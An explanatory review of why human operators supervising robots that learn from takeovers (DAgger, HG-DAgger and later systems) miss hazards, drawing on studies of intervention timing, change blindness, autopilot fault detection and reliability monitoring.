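# Hazards that human operators do not recognise when supervising learning robots

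## What does it mean for a robot's operator to miss a hazard?

Many robots learn part of their work from operators who watch them attempt a task, in person or over video, and take control when something looks wrong. Roboticists call this a takeover or an intervention. The operator's actions after taking control become training data that changes the robot's policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into actions.

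The method puts human effort where the robot goes wrong, but it depends on what the operator can see and knows. If the operator does not recognise that the robot is doing something dangerous, they do not take over or correct it, and the recording looks much like a recording of good work.

### The training loop

Training starts with a person steering the robot through the task many times, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions. Copying alone tends to fail because the first mistake carries the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it errs more often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrations cover, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach T²ε,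 compared with Tε if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. At an error rate of one per cent over 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes instead of half a mistake.

Their remedy, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's advice in the places the learner reaches on its own. The current policy runs. For each state along the way the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken, these answers join the earlier data, a new policy trains on the whole pile, and the cycle repeats. Under the assumptions of the proof, the best policy π in the resulting series satisfies

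J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1)

Here J is the expected total cost of doing the task and π\* is the expert. The factor u is an upper limit on how much one wrong action adds to the cost if the expert acts from then on, and ε_N is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the states visited. The penalty now grows with T instead of T². But the bound only limits the learned policy's cost relative to the expert's. If the expert's own way of doing the task runs into a hazard, J(π\*) already includes the harm, and the bound does not reduce it.

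Giving an answer for every state is hard for a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task with 20 commands a second would need 600 answers per attempt. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had already proposed a more natural division of labour in *HG-DAgger*. The policy drives until the expert sees that it has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only the actions from those recoveries join the training data. HG stands for human-gated, which means that the operator alone decides when to take over. Formally, the operator has control exactly when the robot is outside a permitted set of states, which contains the states that are safe "as judged by the human expert".

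Kelly and colleagues tested their human-gated method, HG-DAgger, on a road with stationary cars, first in simulation and then with a real car and simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 samples on the real car, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain copying had one collision and six departures. They warn that these counts are too small to be of much statistical significance. The dangers were other cars and the edge of the road, which any driver sees and understands at once. Their mathematical model also assumes that the expert sees the full state of the world, while the policy gets only a partial observation. They therefore say in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the expert cannot quickly identify unsafe situations and react to them.

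HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to decide which states are risky. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measures its doubt. Kelly and colleagues log the doubt at each takeover, average the last quarter of those values, and treat any state with doubt above that threshold as risky. In simulation, policies that started below the threshold had a collision rate about 12 times lower than policies that started above it. The operator's judgement therefore affects both what the robot does and which states count as safe.

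Practice in 2026 follows the same pattern with far more capable machines. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) teach a robot with two arms and two 20-jointed hands to pick up a marker pen, pass it from hand to hand, pull off the cap and write a word. They start from a large pretrained model that maps camera images, an instruction and joint positions to movements, and adapt it with 200 demonstrations per task. An operator then watches the robot run and steps in on judging that continuing "would fail or breach a safety boundary". The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. The operator picks a moment in that window, and the robot returns to its position at that moment. A display helps the operator match hand positions with the robot, control passes over two seconds to avoid a jerk, and the operator finishes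 the task. After each round of 50 corrections, they retrain the policy on all the data gathered so far, drawing half of each training batch from the new corrections.

The success rate for passing the pen between hands rose from 10% to 65% after the first round and to 70% after the second. The success criteria concern the pen (a stable grasp, a detached cap, a complete word), so they would not show whether the operator had overlooked a hazard.

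Other current systems rely on the operator just as heavily. In *PAKT* (2026), where people can correct a robot by pushing its arm, the operator intervenes "whenever unsafe or suboptimal behavior arises". *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that human-in-the-loop methods generally leave the person to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), describes clothes-folding experiments in which corrections kept improving the policy after extra demonstrations had begun to help less, so the approach is unlikely to be abandoned.

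The alternative is robot-gated learning, in which the robot decides when to ask for help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger as asking in states that look novel or where it estimates a poor chance of finishing the task. *AutoIntervene* (2026) hands over control automatically when the camera view or the planned action lacks enough support. Triggers like these don't depend on the operator spotting a problem, but because they respond to unfamiliarity and likely failure, they can miss a dangerous action that is familiar and completes the task.

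### Harm, hazard and missed hazard

*Safety aspects* (2014), an international ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The useful unit for a learning robot is a moment in a recording, so a hazard is best defined as a state or action that can lead to harm, even if none follows. For example, carrying a pot with a failing grip is a hazard even if the pot reaches the table safely.

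In the guide, ISO/IEC also defines "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards, as people commonly assume. It then asks designers to identify each hazard in advance, across every stage of a product's life. When a robot learns from operator takeovers, the operator instead has to recognise many of these hazards as the robot works. ISO/IEC adds that workplaces can often control risks through training, procedures and protective equipment, and that homes may have none of these.

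An operator misses a hazard when they cannot see it, do not notice it, or do not understand that it is dangerous. Whether a hazard is missed therefore depends on who is watching and how. An electrician and a student watching the same feed will miss different hazards, and someone standing in the room will miss others.

### Five steps before a useful takeover

A hypothetical kitchen robot cooks and tidies while a remote operator watches through its camera. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real task, in which an arm learns to put a pot on a stove, drop in a carrot and close the lid. In one afternoon, the hypothetical robot does four dangerous things. It carries a hot pan towards a child. Its grip on a full pot gradually loosens. It pushes an open door while someone's hand is behind the door, outside the camera view. It lays a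 wet cloth over a live power strip.

A hazard leads to a useful takeover only if five things happen in order. The hazard has to be visible in the feed, and the operator has to notice it, understand that it is dangerous, judge it worth acting on, and act in time.

| Danger | Visible in the feed | Noticed | Understood as dangerous | Judged worth acting on | Acted on in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
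| Hot pan carried towards a child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the operator is quick |
| Grip that loosens slowly | Faintly | Not until late | Yes, once noticed | Yes, once noticed | Doubtful |
| Hand behind the open door | No | – | – | – | – |
| Wet cloth over a live power strip | Yes | Yes | Not without the knowledge | – | – |

An operator needs no expertise to recognise the hazard with the pan, so the only question is how quickly they notice it. The slipping pot is visible, but it moves so little from one second to the next that the change is hard to see, and the operator is probably watching where the pot is going. The hand is out of the camera's view, so the operator can't see it however closely they watch. In the remote system that Mandlekar and colleagues built, the operator follows a video stream in a web browser and steers with a smartphone, and a person working this way would see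 only what the stream shows of the kitchen. With the cloth, the operator can see everything relevant but approves of the robot putting it down, and may even have been waiting for that.

This way of breaking down a failure is much older than robot learning. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Sequence Models* (2011) describes Jean Surry's 1969 model of industrial accidents, which treats an accident as the outcome of a series of questions. A Swedish successor covers how a danger signals itself, then whether the person perceives the signal, understands it and acts. Researchers who study drivers use similar models. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2023) uses a four-stage framework: detecting a hazard, becoming aware that it is hazardous, selecting a response and carrying it out. These stages correspond closely to steps two to five. Visibility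 deserves its own step in robotics because so many operators see only what a camera sends them.

People can notice a hazard before they understand that it is dangerous, although the evidence for this comes from driving, not robots. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites video studies in which young novice drivers spotted hazards about as early as experienced drivers did. Other studies found that novices then took longer to respond, and that people who rated a hazard as riskier responded faster. These studies found delays, not complete misses, so they support treating understanding as a separate step but don't show how often it fails completely.

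An old criticism of the accident models also applies here. A research group in Malmö applied the Swedish model to 60 investigated accidents and found that it treated the danger as given and covered only the individual's behaviour. This created an illusion of free choice, since only management could have avoided some of the dangers. The operator is in the same position with the hand behind the door, because whoever chose the camera position determined whether the operator could see it.

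### Accepted risks and late takeovers

An operator who does not take over from the robot has not always missed a hazard. The operator may see the robot carry the pot close to the edge of the counter, know that it could fall, and let the robot continue because stopping takes time and the pot will probably not fall. This operator has completed the first three steps and, at the fourth, decided not to intervene. The Campbell Institute's *Risk Perception*, a review of research on risk-taking, makes the same distinction between the ability to recognise a risk and the willingness to accept it. The recording looks the same whether the operator missed the hazard or accepted it, but the remedies differ, because a second camera or a lesson in electrical safety will not help an operator who already knew the danger.

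An operator who takes over late has failed at the last step, and there is direct evidence of this from robots. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) studied a wheeled robot driving off-road. Three annotators reviewed each drive that had ended in a takeover and marked the first frame at which keeping to the path would lead into the hazard, which Kang and Seo call the perception onset. The onset precedes the takeover because people typically wait until failure is clearly near. Kang and Seo trained an alarm on these onsets. With every method tuned to ten false alarms an hour, their alarm caught 85 of 142 events at five new sites, while the best of nine other methods caught 26. However, the annotators knew that a takeover had followed in every case. If the operator did not react to a hazard, it has no onset in these data and its frames count as normal driving.

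When an operator takes over late, the data still includes a correction, though a worse one. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which studies a robot-gated setting, identifies timing as a key factor in how much a policy gains. Zhu and colleagues address late takeovers with a five-second rewind, which lets a correction begin before the error has grown. Jiang and colleagues give the operator a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the room 1.5 seconds ahead, so the operator can take over before the mistake. With five correction episodes per condition, average success rose from 44.0% under HG-DAgger to 70.3% with the headset for one type of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% for another.

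The preview and the rewind help only if the operator objects. The preview would show the gripper carrying the cloth to the power strip, where the operator expects it to go, so the operator would see no reason to object. The rewind restores the robot's earlier position but does not undo changes to the objects around it. Zhu and colleagues could not use corrections for turning the pen within one hand because they could not put the pen back as it had been. Five seconds can also be too short a rewind. If the pot began to slip a minute ago, going back five seconds returns the robot to a grip that is already failing. This is a missed hazard until the operator notices it, and a late takeover after that.

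A takeover also doesn't prove that the operator recognised a hazard. People step in for many reasons, and novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) relied on plain signs such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Suppose the kitchen operator does take over while the robot is laying down the wet cloth, but only because the cloth is crooked. The correction goes into the training data, and the robot learns to lay the cloth straight but still puts it over the power strip.

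## What makes operators take over, and which dangers do not?

Danger may not be the main reason operators take over. To find out what prompts them, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. All eight already knew how to steer a robot remotely. They watched one camera view of the workspace and another close to the gripper, and could take control at any time with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

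### Stalled progress

Researchers often test training methods on simulated operators, many of which react to a bad action as soon as it happens. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether real people do the same. For each task they trained a reference policy and used it to score the recordings. One score, Q\*(s, a), estimates how well things will go if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the reference policy from then on. A second score, V\*(s), rates the state alone. Because the only reward was for completing the task, V\*(s) is roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps still needed and γ is slightly below 1, so the score rises as the robot gets closer to finishing.

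People tended to let a single bad move pass and to take over once the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal. For every participant, progress, measured as the change in V\* over the previous k steps, was lower before takeovers than at other moments. Individual bad actions did not seem to prompt takeovers. When people took over, the robot's action did not score clearly worse than the reference policy's action, and the ratio between the two scores was almost the same as at other moments.

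Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model of the intervention probability φ, the chance of a takeover at time t:

φ = α, if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ

φ = β, otherwise

Here k is how many steps the operator looks back, and δ is the improvement below which progress counts as stalled. The takeover probability is α during a stall and β the rest of the time. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot needs 50 more steps, so V\* is about 0.61. After ten good steps, V\* is about 0.67, an improvement of 0.06. If the robot spends those ten steps fumbling instead, the improvement is zero, and with δ at 0.03 the takeover probability changes from β to α.

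The model predicted takeovers better than the alternatives did in recordings not used to fit it, but it was far from accurate. It caught 61% of the interventions, and only 17.5% of its takeover predictions were correct. A model based on bad actions caught 45%, with 11.4% of its predictions correct, and random guessing at the true takeover rate scored 8.4% on both measures. Stalled progress is therefore a real cue, but the model does not capture much of what prompts people to intervene.

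In a second test, Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether the progress model could stand in for people when researchers compare training methods. Four people supervised six methods on two of the tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success rate. Simulated operators that followed the model produced the same ranking, a Spearman correlation of 1.0. Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. This shows that the model is useful for comparing methods, but a ranking can be right even when the model is wrong about why people took over on particular occasions.

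Nothing in the simulation could hurt anyone, and the scores covered only success at the task, so any conclusion about hazards is an inference. A hazard that does not slow the task lacks the cue these operators responded to. When the kitchen robot lays a wet cloth over a live power strip, every step brings it closer to its goal, so V\* rises on schedule and the takeover probability stays at β, as it would during safe work. The same is true when a pot keeps moving towards the table while the robot's grip on it loosens.

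Operators can still stop a robot that is making good progress. Almost anyone would stop the one carrying a hot pan towards a child. But without a stall to draw attention, they have to recognise the hazard itself. Let q be the recognition probability, the chance that an operator perceives a given hazard as a hazard. If the operator acts on every hazard they recognise, and otherwise takes over at the ordinary rate, then

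φ = q + (1 − q)β

With β at 2%, the probability of a takeover is 51% for a hazard that half of all operators recognise and 2% for one that nobody recognises, the same as for harmless work. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a related model with the same gap. In that model, the operator takes over once the robot's accumulated error reaches a threshold, and an action that the operator does not count as an error adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is.

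The Q-OIL study may overstate how much a robot's progress affects operators' decisions to take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues introduced participants to an intervention protocol before they began, and say participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If the protocol told participants to look for slow progress, the result partly reflects the instructions.

The takeovers were also weak evidence that the robot's actions were poor. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Someone who steps in because the robot seems stuck may not know what it should do instead.

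### Motion that looks wrong

People also respond to how a robot moves. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. They trained a model to predict when each first correction would come from seven features of the arm's motion, including how directly it headed for the goal, how steadily it moved and how efficient its path was. The timing depended on the arm's earlier motion as well as its motion at that moment, which agrees with Q-OIL.

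Another result fits less well. The predictions mostly improved when Wang and colleagues removed the arm's distance from the goal as a feature, although a series of distances directly records progress. Removing directness or efficiency made the predictions worse at several stages of the movement. The researchers attribute this to people attending less to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. If so, operators would also fail to correct a dangerous movement that was smooth and direct. This is again an inference, because none of the seven features measured danger.

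*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes people stopping a robot because it moved unexpectedly, not because it stalled. A group was experimenting with replaying recorded movements on two robots that looked identical but stood in different surroundings, and mistakenly played one robot's recording on the other. A 40-second video shows people slowly realising that something is wrong, exchanging glances and making worried noises, before someone presses the red stop button.

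Operators leave some failures uncorrected even when anyone could recognise them. In an earlier, smaller study of the shape task, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a robot arm that would fail in either 48 or 16 of its 64 attempts if left alone. They report that participants left 11.3% of the failures uncorrected with the less competent robot and 2.8% with the more competent one.

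The direction of that difference is doubtful. If people missed 11.3% of 48 failures, about five of the roughly 21 uncorrected attempts would be failures. That is about a quarter, but Wang and colleagues put the share at 4.1%. Their figures do support the claim that people sometimes let a robot put a shape in the wrong place even when they are watching for that mistake. However, a misplaced shape is not a hazard, and they report no rate for missed hazards.

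### Experience and instructions

In the tunnel study from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, experienced operators stepped in later than less experienced ones. The 27 participants (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators) watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to, which ended the scenario. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour up to that point. The researchers measured each person's timing against a baseline of ten seconds after the robot reached a planned failure point and stayed stuck.

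Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both other groups. They said they took over not only when the robot stalled, but also when it was near a wall or returned to a tunnel it had already explored. "The robot was stuck near a wall," one explained. Experienced operators gave the robot longer to free itself, and one thought afterwards that it might have done so with more time.

Although the novices acted early, their help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with working alone, whereas help from the other two groups did. Novices were still confident in their interventions, rating them 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 among experienced operators and 4.2 in the intermediate group. Only 19 people gave ratings, but an operator's confidence seems to be a poor guide to the quality of their takeovers.

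These results cannot show who recognises danger better, because none of the planned failures threatened a person. The robot either got stuck or, in one scenario, chose a poor route. Waiting ten seconds may be sensible when a robot is nudging a tunnel wall but disastrous when it is pressing on someone's hand. The comparison between groups is also rough, because there were only five experienced operators and the statistical analysis treats each person's four interventions as if they came from different people.

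The scenario with the poor route comes closest to testing a fault without a stall. The robot kept moving, but at a junction it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this. That fits the inference from Q-OIL, but the wrong turn came late in the mission, and anyone who had already intervened never saw it.

Participants relied on similar cues with a real robot in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026). Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the labels it gave to objects. They relied mainly on seeing the robot stop, slow down or revisit explored areas, and they found it hard to divide their attention between the two tasks.

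An alarm trained to decide when to call the operator raised the area explored in ten minutes from 569 to 678 square metres. It can make up for an operator who is looking elsewhere. But its training rewarded newly explored ground, which would not teach it to call for help when the robot is exploring quickly and dangerously.

Instructions also affect when people take over. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit windows into wall openings. Their installers were instructed to take over when it was uncertain whether the robot could still finish safely and recover from its position. Each takeover is meant to mark a boundary of safe operation, although the simulation exposed no one to a real hazard.

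Under the protocol in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), operators guide the robot fully for the first three to five attempts. After that, if they see it go badly off course, they must leave it alone until time runs out, so that it can explore. They step in early only after it has gone wrong twice at the same place. An operator who follows this protocol may therefore see a problem and not intervene.

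### Two models of the operator's judgement

The progress model describes when people take over but leaves out what they believe about the situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision itself. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar is more likely to step in if it is made of glass than if it is plastic, and less likely to step in if doing so takes a lot of effort. In a slightly simplified form, the model is

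φ = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Q(s, a_h) is the value of the action the operator would take. E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the operator expects from the robot, since people usually have to decide whether to take over before they see what it does. The effort of intervening is c, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 1. If the operator's action is worth 3 more than the robot's expected action, as with the glass jar, the takeover probability is Φ(3 − 1), or 98%. If the difference is only 0.5, as it might be with the plastic jar, the probability is 31%.

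Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten people who supervised a real robot arm fitting a block through a hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it considers only the current state, which is a serious limit because the robot's recent history mattered so much in the other studies. They also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

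A more important assumption for missed hazards is that Q is the true value of an action and the operator is an expert who makes some random errors. An operator who does not know that a wet cloth on a live power strip is dangerous is not making a random error. They see no difference in value between the robot's action and their own. With c at 1, their takeover probability is therefore Φ(−1), or 16%, however severe the possible shock. To represent this operator, Q would have to be the value they believe the action has.

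An older model, from *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018), assumes that operators have their own boundary between safe and unsafe states. It starts with a function V(x), unrelated to the V\* above, which is negative if a robot in state x can no longer be sure of avoiding every obstacle, even with the best possible steering. In this model, the operator has their own version, V_S(x), based on how they think the robot moves, and adds a safety margin μ. They take over when V_S(x) falls to μ, give or take some random error.

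To find this boundary, McPherson and colleagues showed people a simulated vehicle driving towards an obstacle, recorded where they took over, and compared these points with candidate boundaries. Each candidate assumed a different limit on how sharply the vehicle can turn. The best match gave V_S, and μ is the average of V_S at the takeover points.

In the next stage, teams of vehicles crossed a field of obstacles, and participants had to remove any obstacle a vehicle failed to detect. When the vehicles turned away at the participant's own boundary instead of the true one, needless interventions fell from 12.54 to 7.31 per trial. Takeovers can therefore reveal where a person thinks danger begins, at least for obstacles in plain view.

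This model assumes that operators do not miss hazards. It requires the operator to step in before the robot leaves the truly safe region, and McPherson and colleagues excluded participants whose estimated boundaries were less cautious than this requires. The estimate also uses only the places where people intervened, so a hazard that never prompts a takeover cannot affect the boundary.

Without these assumptions, both models can represent a missed hazard. The table shows where the kitchen robot's dangers would appear in each model. The entries follow from the formulas and are not findings from either study.

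| Situation | In MILE | In the safe-set model |
|---|---|---|
| A hand behind the door, out of view | The operator judges a state s that does not include the hand | The hand is missing from the operator's set of obstacles |
| A wet cloth over a live power strip | The operator's Q attaches no cost to the action | The wet power strip is missing from the operator's set of things to avoid |
| A grip that loosens slowly | The operator expects the robot to keep hold of the pot | The operator's idea of how the robot and pot move leaves out the slip |
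| A pot near the edge, with the risk accepted | The effort c outweighs the expected loss | The operator keeps only a small margin μ |

In MILE, accepting a risk and missing a hazard can give the same takeover probability. The probability is 16% for an operator who accepts the risk, seeing a difference in value of 1 but finding it hard to step in (c = 2), and also for one who misses the hazard, seeing no difference but finding it easier to step in (c = 1).

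## Why do slowly developing faults go unnoticed?

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators often step in when a robot stops making progress. A fault that slows the robot only slightly gives them little to react to, and it can grow for minutes or weeks before anything prompts them to take over. Such faults go unnoticed partly because the machine can keep working normally while they build up, and partly because of how people see gradual change.

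### Faults that leave the robot looking normal

The kitchen robot's grip can weaken for some time before the pot it holds starts to slip. A two-fingered gripper holds a pot by friction, and the pot stays in place as long as 2μN is at least its weight, where N is the force of each finger and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 2 kg pot weighs about 20 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 20 newtons. If each finger starts at 30 newtons and an air leak removes 0.1 newtons every second, the pot does not move for the first 100 seconds, and the camera shows a secure grip. The pot begins to slip slowly only after that, and an operator might faintly see it.

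A motor that holds an arm out against gravity produces heat even when the arm is still. As the motor's windings warm up, their resistance rises, and the controller raises the voltage to keep the arm in position. The arm looks the same until the motor reaches its temperature limit. The controller then cuts the power, and the arm can drop.

Calibration errors and cable damage also start small. If the zero point of a shoulder joint drifts by a tenth of a degree, a hand one metre away ends up 1.7 millimetres from where it should be. At one degree the error is 17 millimetres, enough to spoil a grasp. In a cable that bends with every movement, copper strands break one at a time, and the remaining strands carry the signal until it starts to cut out in certain arm positions.

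These examples are based on basic mechanics rather than measurements of robots. A documented case of the same pattern comes from aviation. Flight Training (2025), a magazine for pilots, describes a light aircraft cruising on autopilot while a voltage fault slowly moved its trim, the setting that balances the nose, towards nose-down. The autopilot compensated and held the altitude, so the pilot could not detect the growing fault from the altitude. For older aircraft without a warning for this, the magazine suggests that pilots rest a knee against the trim wheel to feel it move.

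*Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) describes a flight simulator study in which the autopilot at first countered the effect of a runaway trim motor and so hid the problem. Many robots also use feedback to hold a position, so an operator who watches only the position can miss how much force the robot is using to hold it.

### Visible changes that people do not see

People often miss a slow change even when all of it is in plain view. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, used pairs of photographs that differed in one object, such as a house with and without its chimney. When one photograph instantly replaced the other, nine people found 97% of the changes. Another eleven watched the object fade in or out over 12 seconds, and they found only 64%, even though they knew that an object would appear or disappear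 and were searching for it.

Gradual colour changes were much harder to notice. People found 92% of colour changes when they were instant, but a group of twelve found only 31% when they took 12 seconds. Simons and colleagues had expected gradual colour changes to be harder because a half-faded chimney looks odd, whereas every colour along the way looks plausible. Slow robot faults resemble the colour changes because an arm that is two millimetres off still looks normal.

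Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. People who saw only one photograph from each pair guessed the location of the change correctly 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours. If participants guessed equally well when they missed a gradual change, they actually saw about 57% of the object changes and 14% of the colour changes.

A sudden change causes a flicker that draws the eye to the right place. A slow fade gives a weaker signal that people can see if they are already looking there, but it does not attract their attention. The size of the changed area made no significant difference.

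Watching continuously can be a disadvantage. In another condition, Simons and colleagues hid the moment of change behind a quarter-second blank screen, so that people had to compare the scene with their memory of it. Participants found 41% of the colour changes this way, more than the group that could watch the change happen. One participant in a pilot study discovered a similar method herself, studying the picture at the start and then closing her eyes until the film ended.

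Perception may also lag behind a slow change. In *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* (Frey and Whitney, 2026), online participants watched a cartoon couch slowly change colour for up to 40 seconds and then picked its current colour from a wheel. In one experiment, 155 of 198 people said they had not noticed a change, although the amount of change varied at random and some had little to notice. People tended to choose a colour from earlier in the film, and their error grew the longer the couch had been changing. After the full 40 seconds, their answers matched the couch's colour from about 13 seconds earlier in one experiment and 27 seconds earlier in another.

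Frey and Whitney explain this as serial dependence, a tendency to see an object as more like its recent past than it is. The error shrank when the couch turned into a boat of the same colour just before people answered, which suggests that the bias is tied to the object and is not a fixed delay in seeing colour. Trying harder may not help, because twelve people in a laboratory version did many trials and knew that the colour would change, yet their answers were still biased towards earlier colours.

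People also miss gradual changes to important features. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006) found that only 15% of observers noticed a gradual change within a single trial, though people detected changes to faces better than colour changes to other objects.

These percentages cannot simply be applied to robots. In some ways a slow change is easier to spot in a photograph, because nothing else moves, and participants in the 2000 study knew that every film contained a change. A robot's operator sees constant movement, does not know whether there is a fault, and is usually watching the task. But the operator also has more than 12 seconds, may hear a motor straining, and may eventually see the fault's consequences. The experiments do show that people can look directly at a slow change without noticing it.

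### Slow and sudden failures in aircraft

Pilots who supervise an autopilot are a closer match to robot operators, because they watch a moving machine and can take control. Beringer and Harris gave 24 pilots faults to handle in a simulated light aircraft. The pilots took 3.2 seconds on average to respond when a faulty servo rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second, but 16.6 seconds when a faulty sensor made the nose drop by 0.2 degrees a second. They took longest to diagnose a slow drift in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. The average was 48.8 seconds, and one pilot needed more than four minutes.

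These faults differed in kind as well as in speed, so the comparison is rough. An earlier experiment with 29 pilots included two faults that both rolled the aircraft, one at 6 degrees a second and the other at 1 degree a second. Pilots who responded by disconnecting the autopilot straight away took an average of 5.9 seconds for the fast roll and 11.7 seconds for the slow one. Although they took twice as long to stop the slow roll, the aircraft would have rolled only about 12 degrees by then, compared with about 35 degrees in the fast roll.

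That result is more encouraging than the one with the photographs, perhaps because the pilots had a fixed standard to compare with. The attitude indicator still read correctly in this experiment, and Beringer and Harris suspect that this shortened the response times. In the drifting-indicator fault, the instrument that pilots normally check was wrong. A robot's operator would face a similar problem if the camera they used to judge the arm's position had slipped out of alignment.

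Slow drifts can be easier to detect than sudden failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews a 1968 simulator experiment in which pilots missed 5 of 216 slow drifts but 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead. A dead autopilot produces no movement of its own, so the aircraft may stay close to its course for a while. Detection may therefore depend more on how soon a fault causes a visible deviation than on whether the fault began suddenly.

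A slow fault can go uncorrected because it looks mild, as well as because nobody notices it. In the study with 29 pilots, some noticed a fault and still left the autopilot on. Seven said that their response depended on the malfunction, and some of these seven would fly through mild failures and disconnect the autopilot only for severe ones. Three pilots never diagnosed the slow pitch fault and flew the aircraft by hand without switching the autopilot off.

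### Watching and steering

Someone steering a machine may feel a fault that an observer cannot. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, Wickens and Kessel (1977) had five student pilots follow a moving target with a cursor, either steering it or watching an autopilot do so. At random moments, the cursor suddenly began to respond differently to control. The students noticed the change much faster when they were steering, and were only slightly less accurate. Wickens and Kessel attribute the faster detection to information the students got through their hands as they adapted to the change, which the screen alone did not provide.

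The advantage of steering by hand may not extend to gradual faults. An earlier experiment by Ephrath found that pilots who only monitored did better than those who steered. Wickens and Kessel point out that the failure in Ephrath's experiment was a gradual displacement from the flight path, which a pilot could correct without learning a new way of steering. Steering by hand would then give the pilot little or no warning of the fault.

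Later studies do not settle whether steering helps people notice faults. According to Gawron's review, 15 professional pilots in Ephrath and Curry's *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* missed failures only when they were controlling the affected direction by hand. In another experiment Gawron reviews, people detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring task manually but less than 40% when it was automated. When Kessel and Wickens tested their explanation by removing the joystick's resistance, detection did not get worse. Steering seems to help when it provides useful cues and leaves people enough attention to use them.

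Under human-gated learning, the operator only watches the robot until they take over, so they cannot feel a joint stiffen or a grip weaken. Many remote controls would not convey those forces even after a takeover.

Wickens and Kessel also propose that a person's idea of normal behaviour gradually shifts towards the faulty behaviour. At first, watching for longer provides more evidence of a fault, but later the evidence loses value because the person has come to expect the faulty behaviour. Their experiment could not test this over long periods because the system returned to normal after six seconds if nobody responded.

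### When mistakes become more common

Some faults appear only as a higher rate of mistakes. A gripper that used to drop one object in twenty might start to drop two in twenty, and no single drop would reveal the change. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied a similar problem with 60 people and an automated system that inspected phone screens for scratches.

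Participants first learned how reliable the system was, either 75% or 90%. They then checked its answers on 100 more screens and pressed a button if they thought its reliability had fallen. Its reliability had either stayed the same or fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points. Any drop was immediate rather than gradual, but there was no alert, so participants had to infer it from the system's mistakes.

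After 100 screens, a system that had started at 90% had to lose 4.6 points before the chance of a report reached 50%. For a system that had started at 75%, a loss of 2.5 points was enough. The fitted curves give these chances that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end:

| Actual loss | Started at 75% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

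People were less likely to report a small decline in the more reliable system, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. Higher reliability seems to have made them more cautious about reporting a failure without making them worse at telling a real decline from chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that people with high expectations tend to dismiss early mistakes as random.

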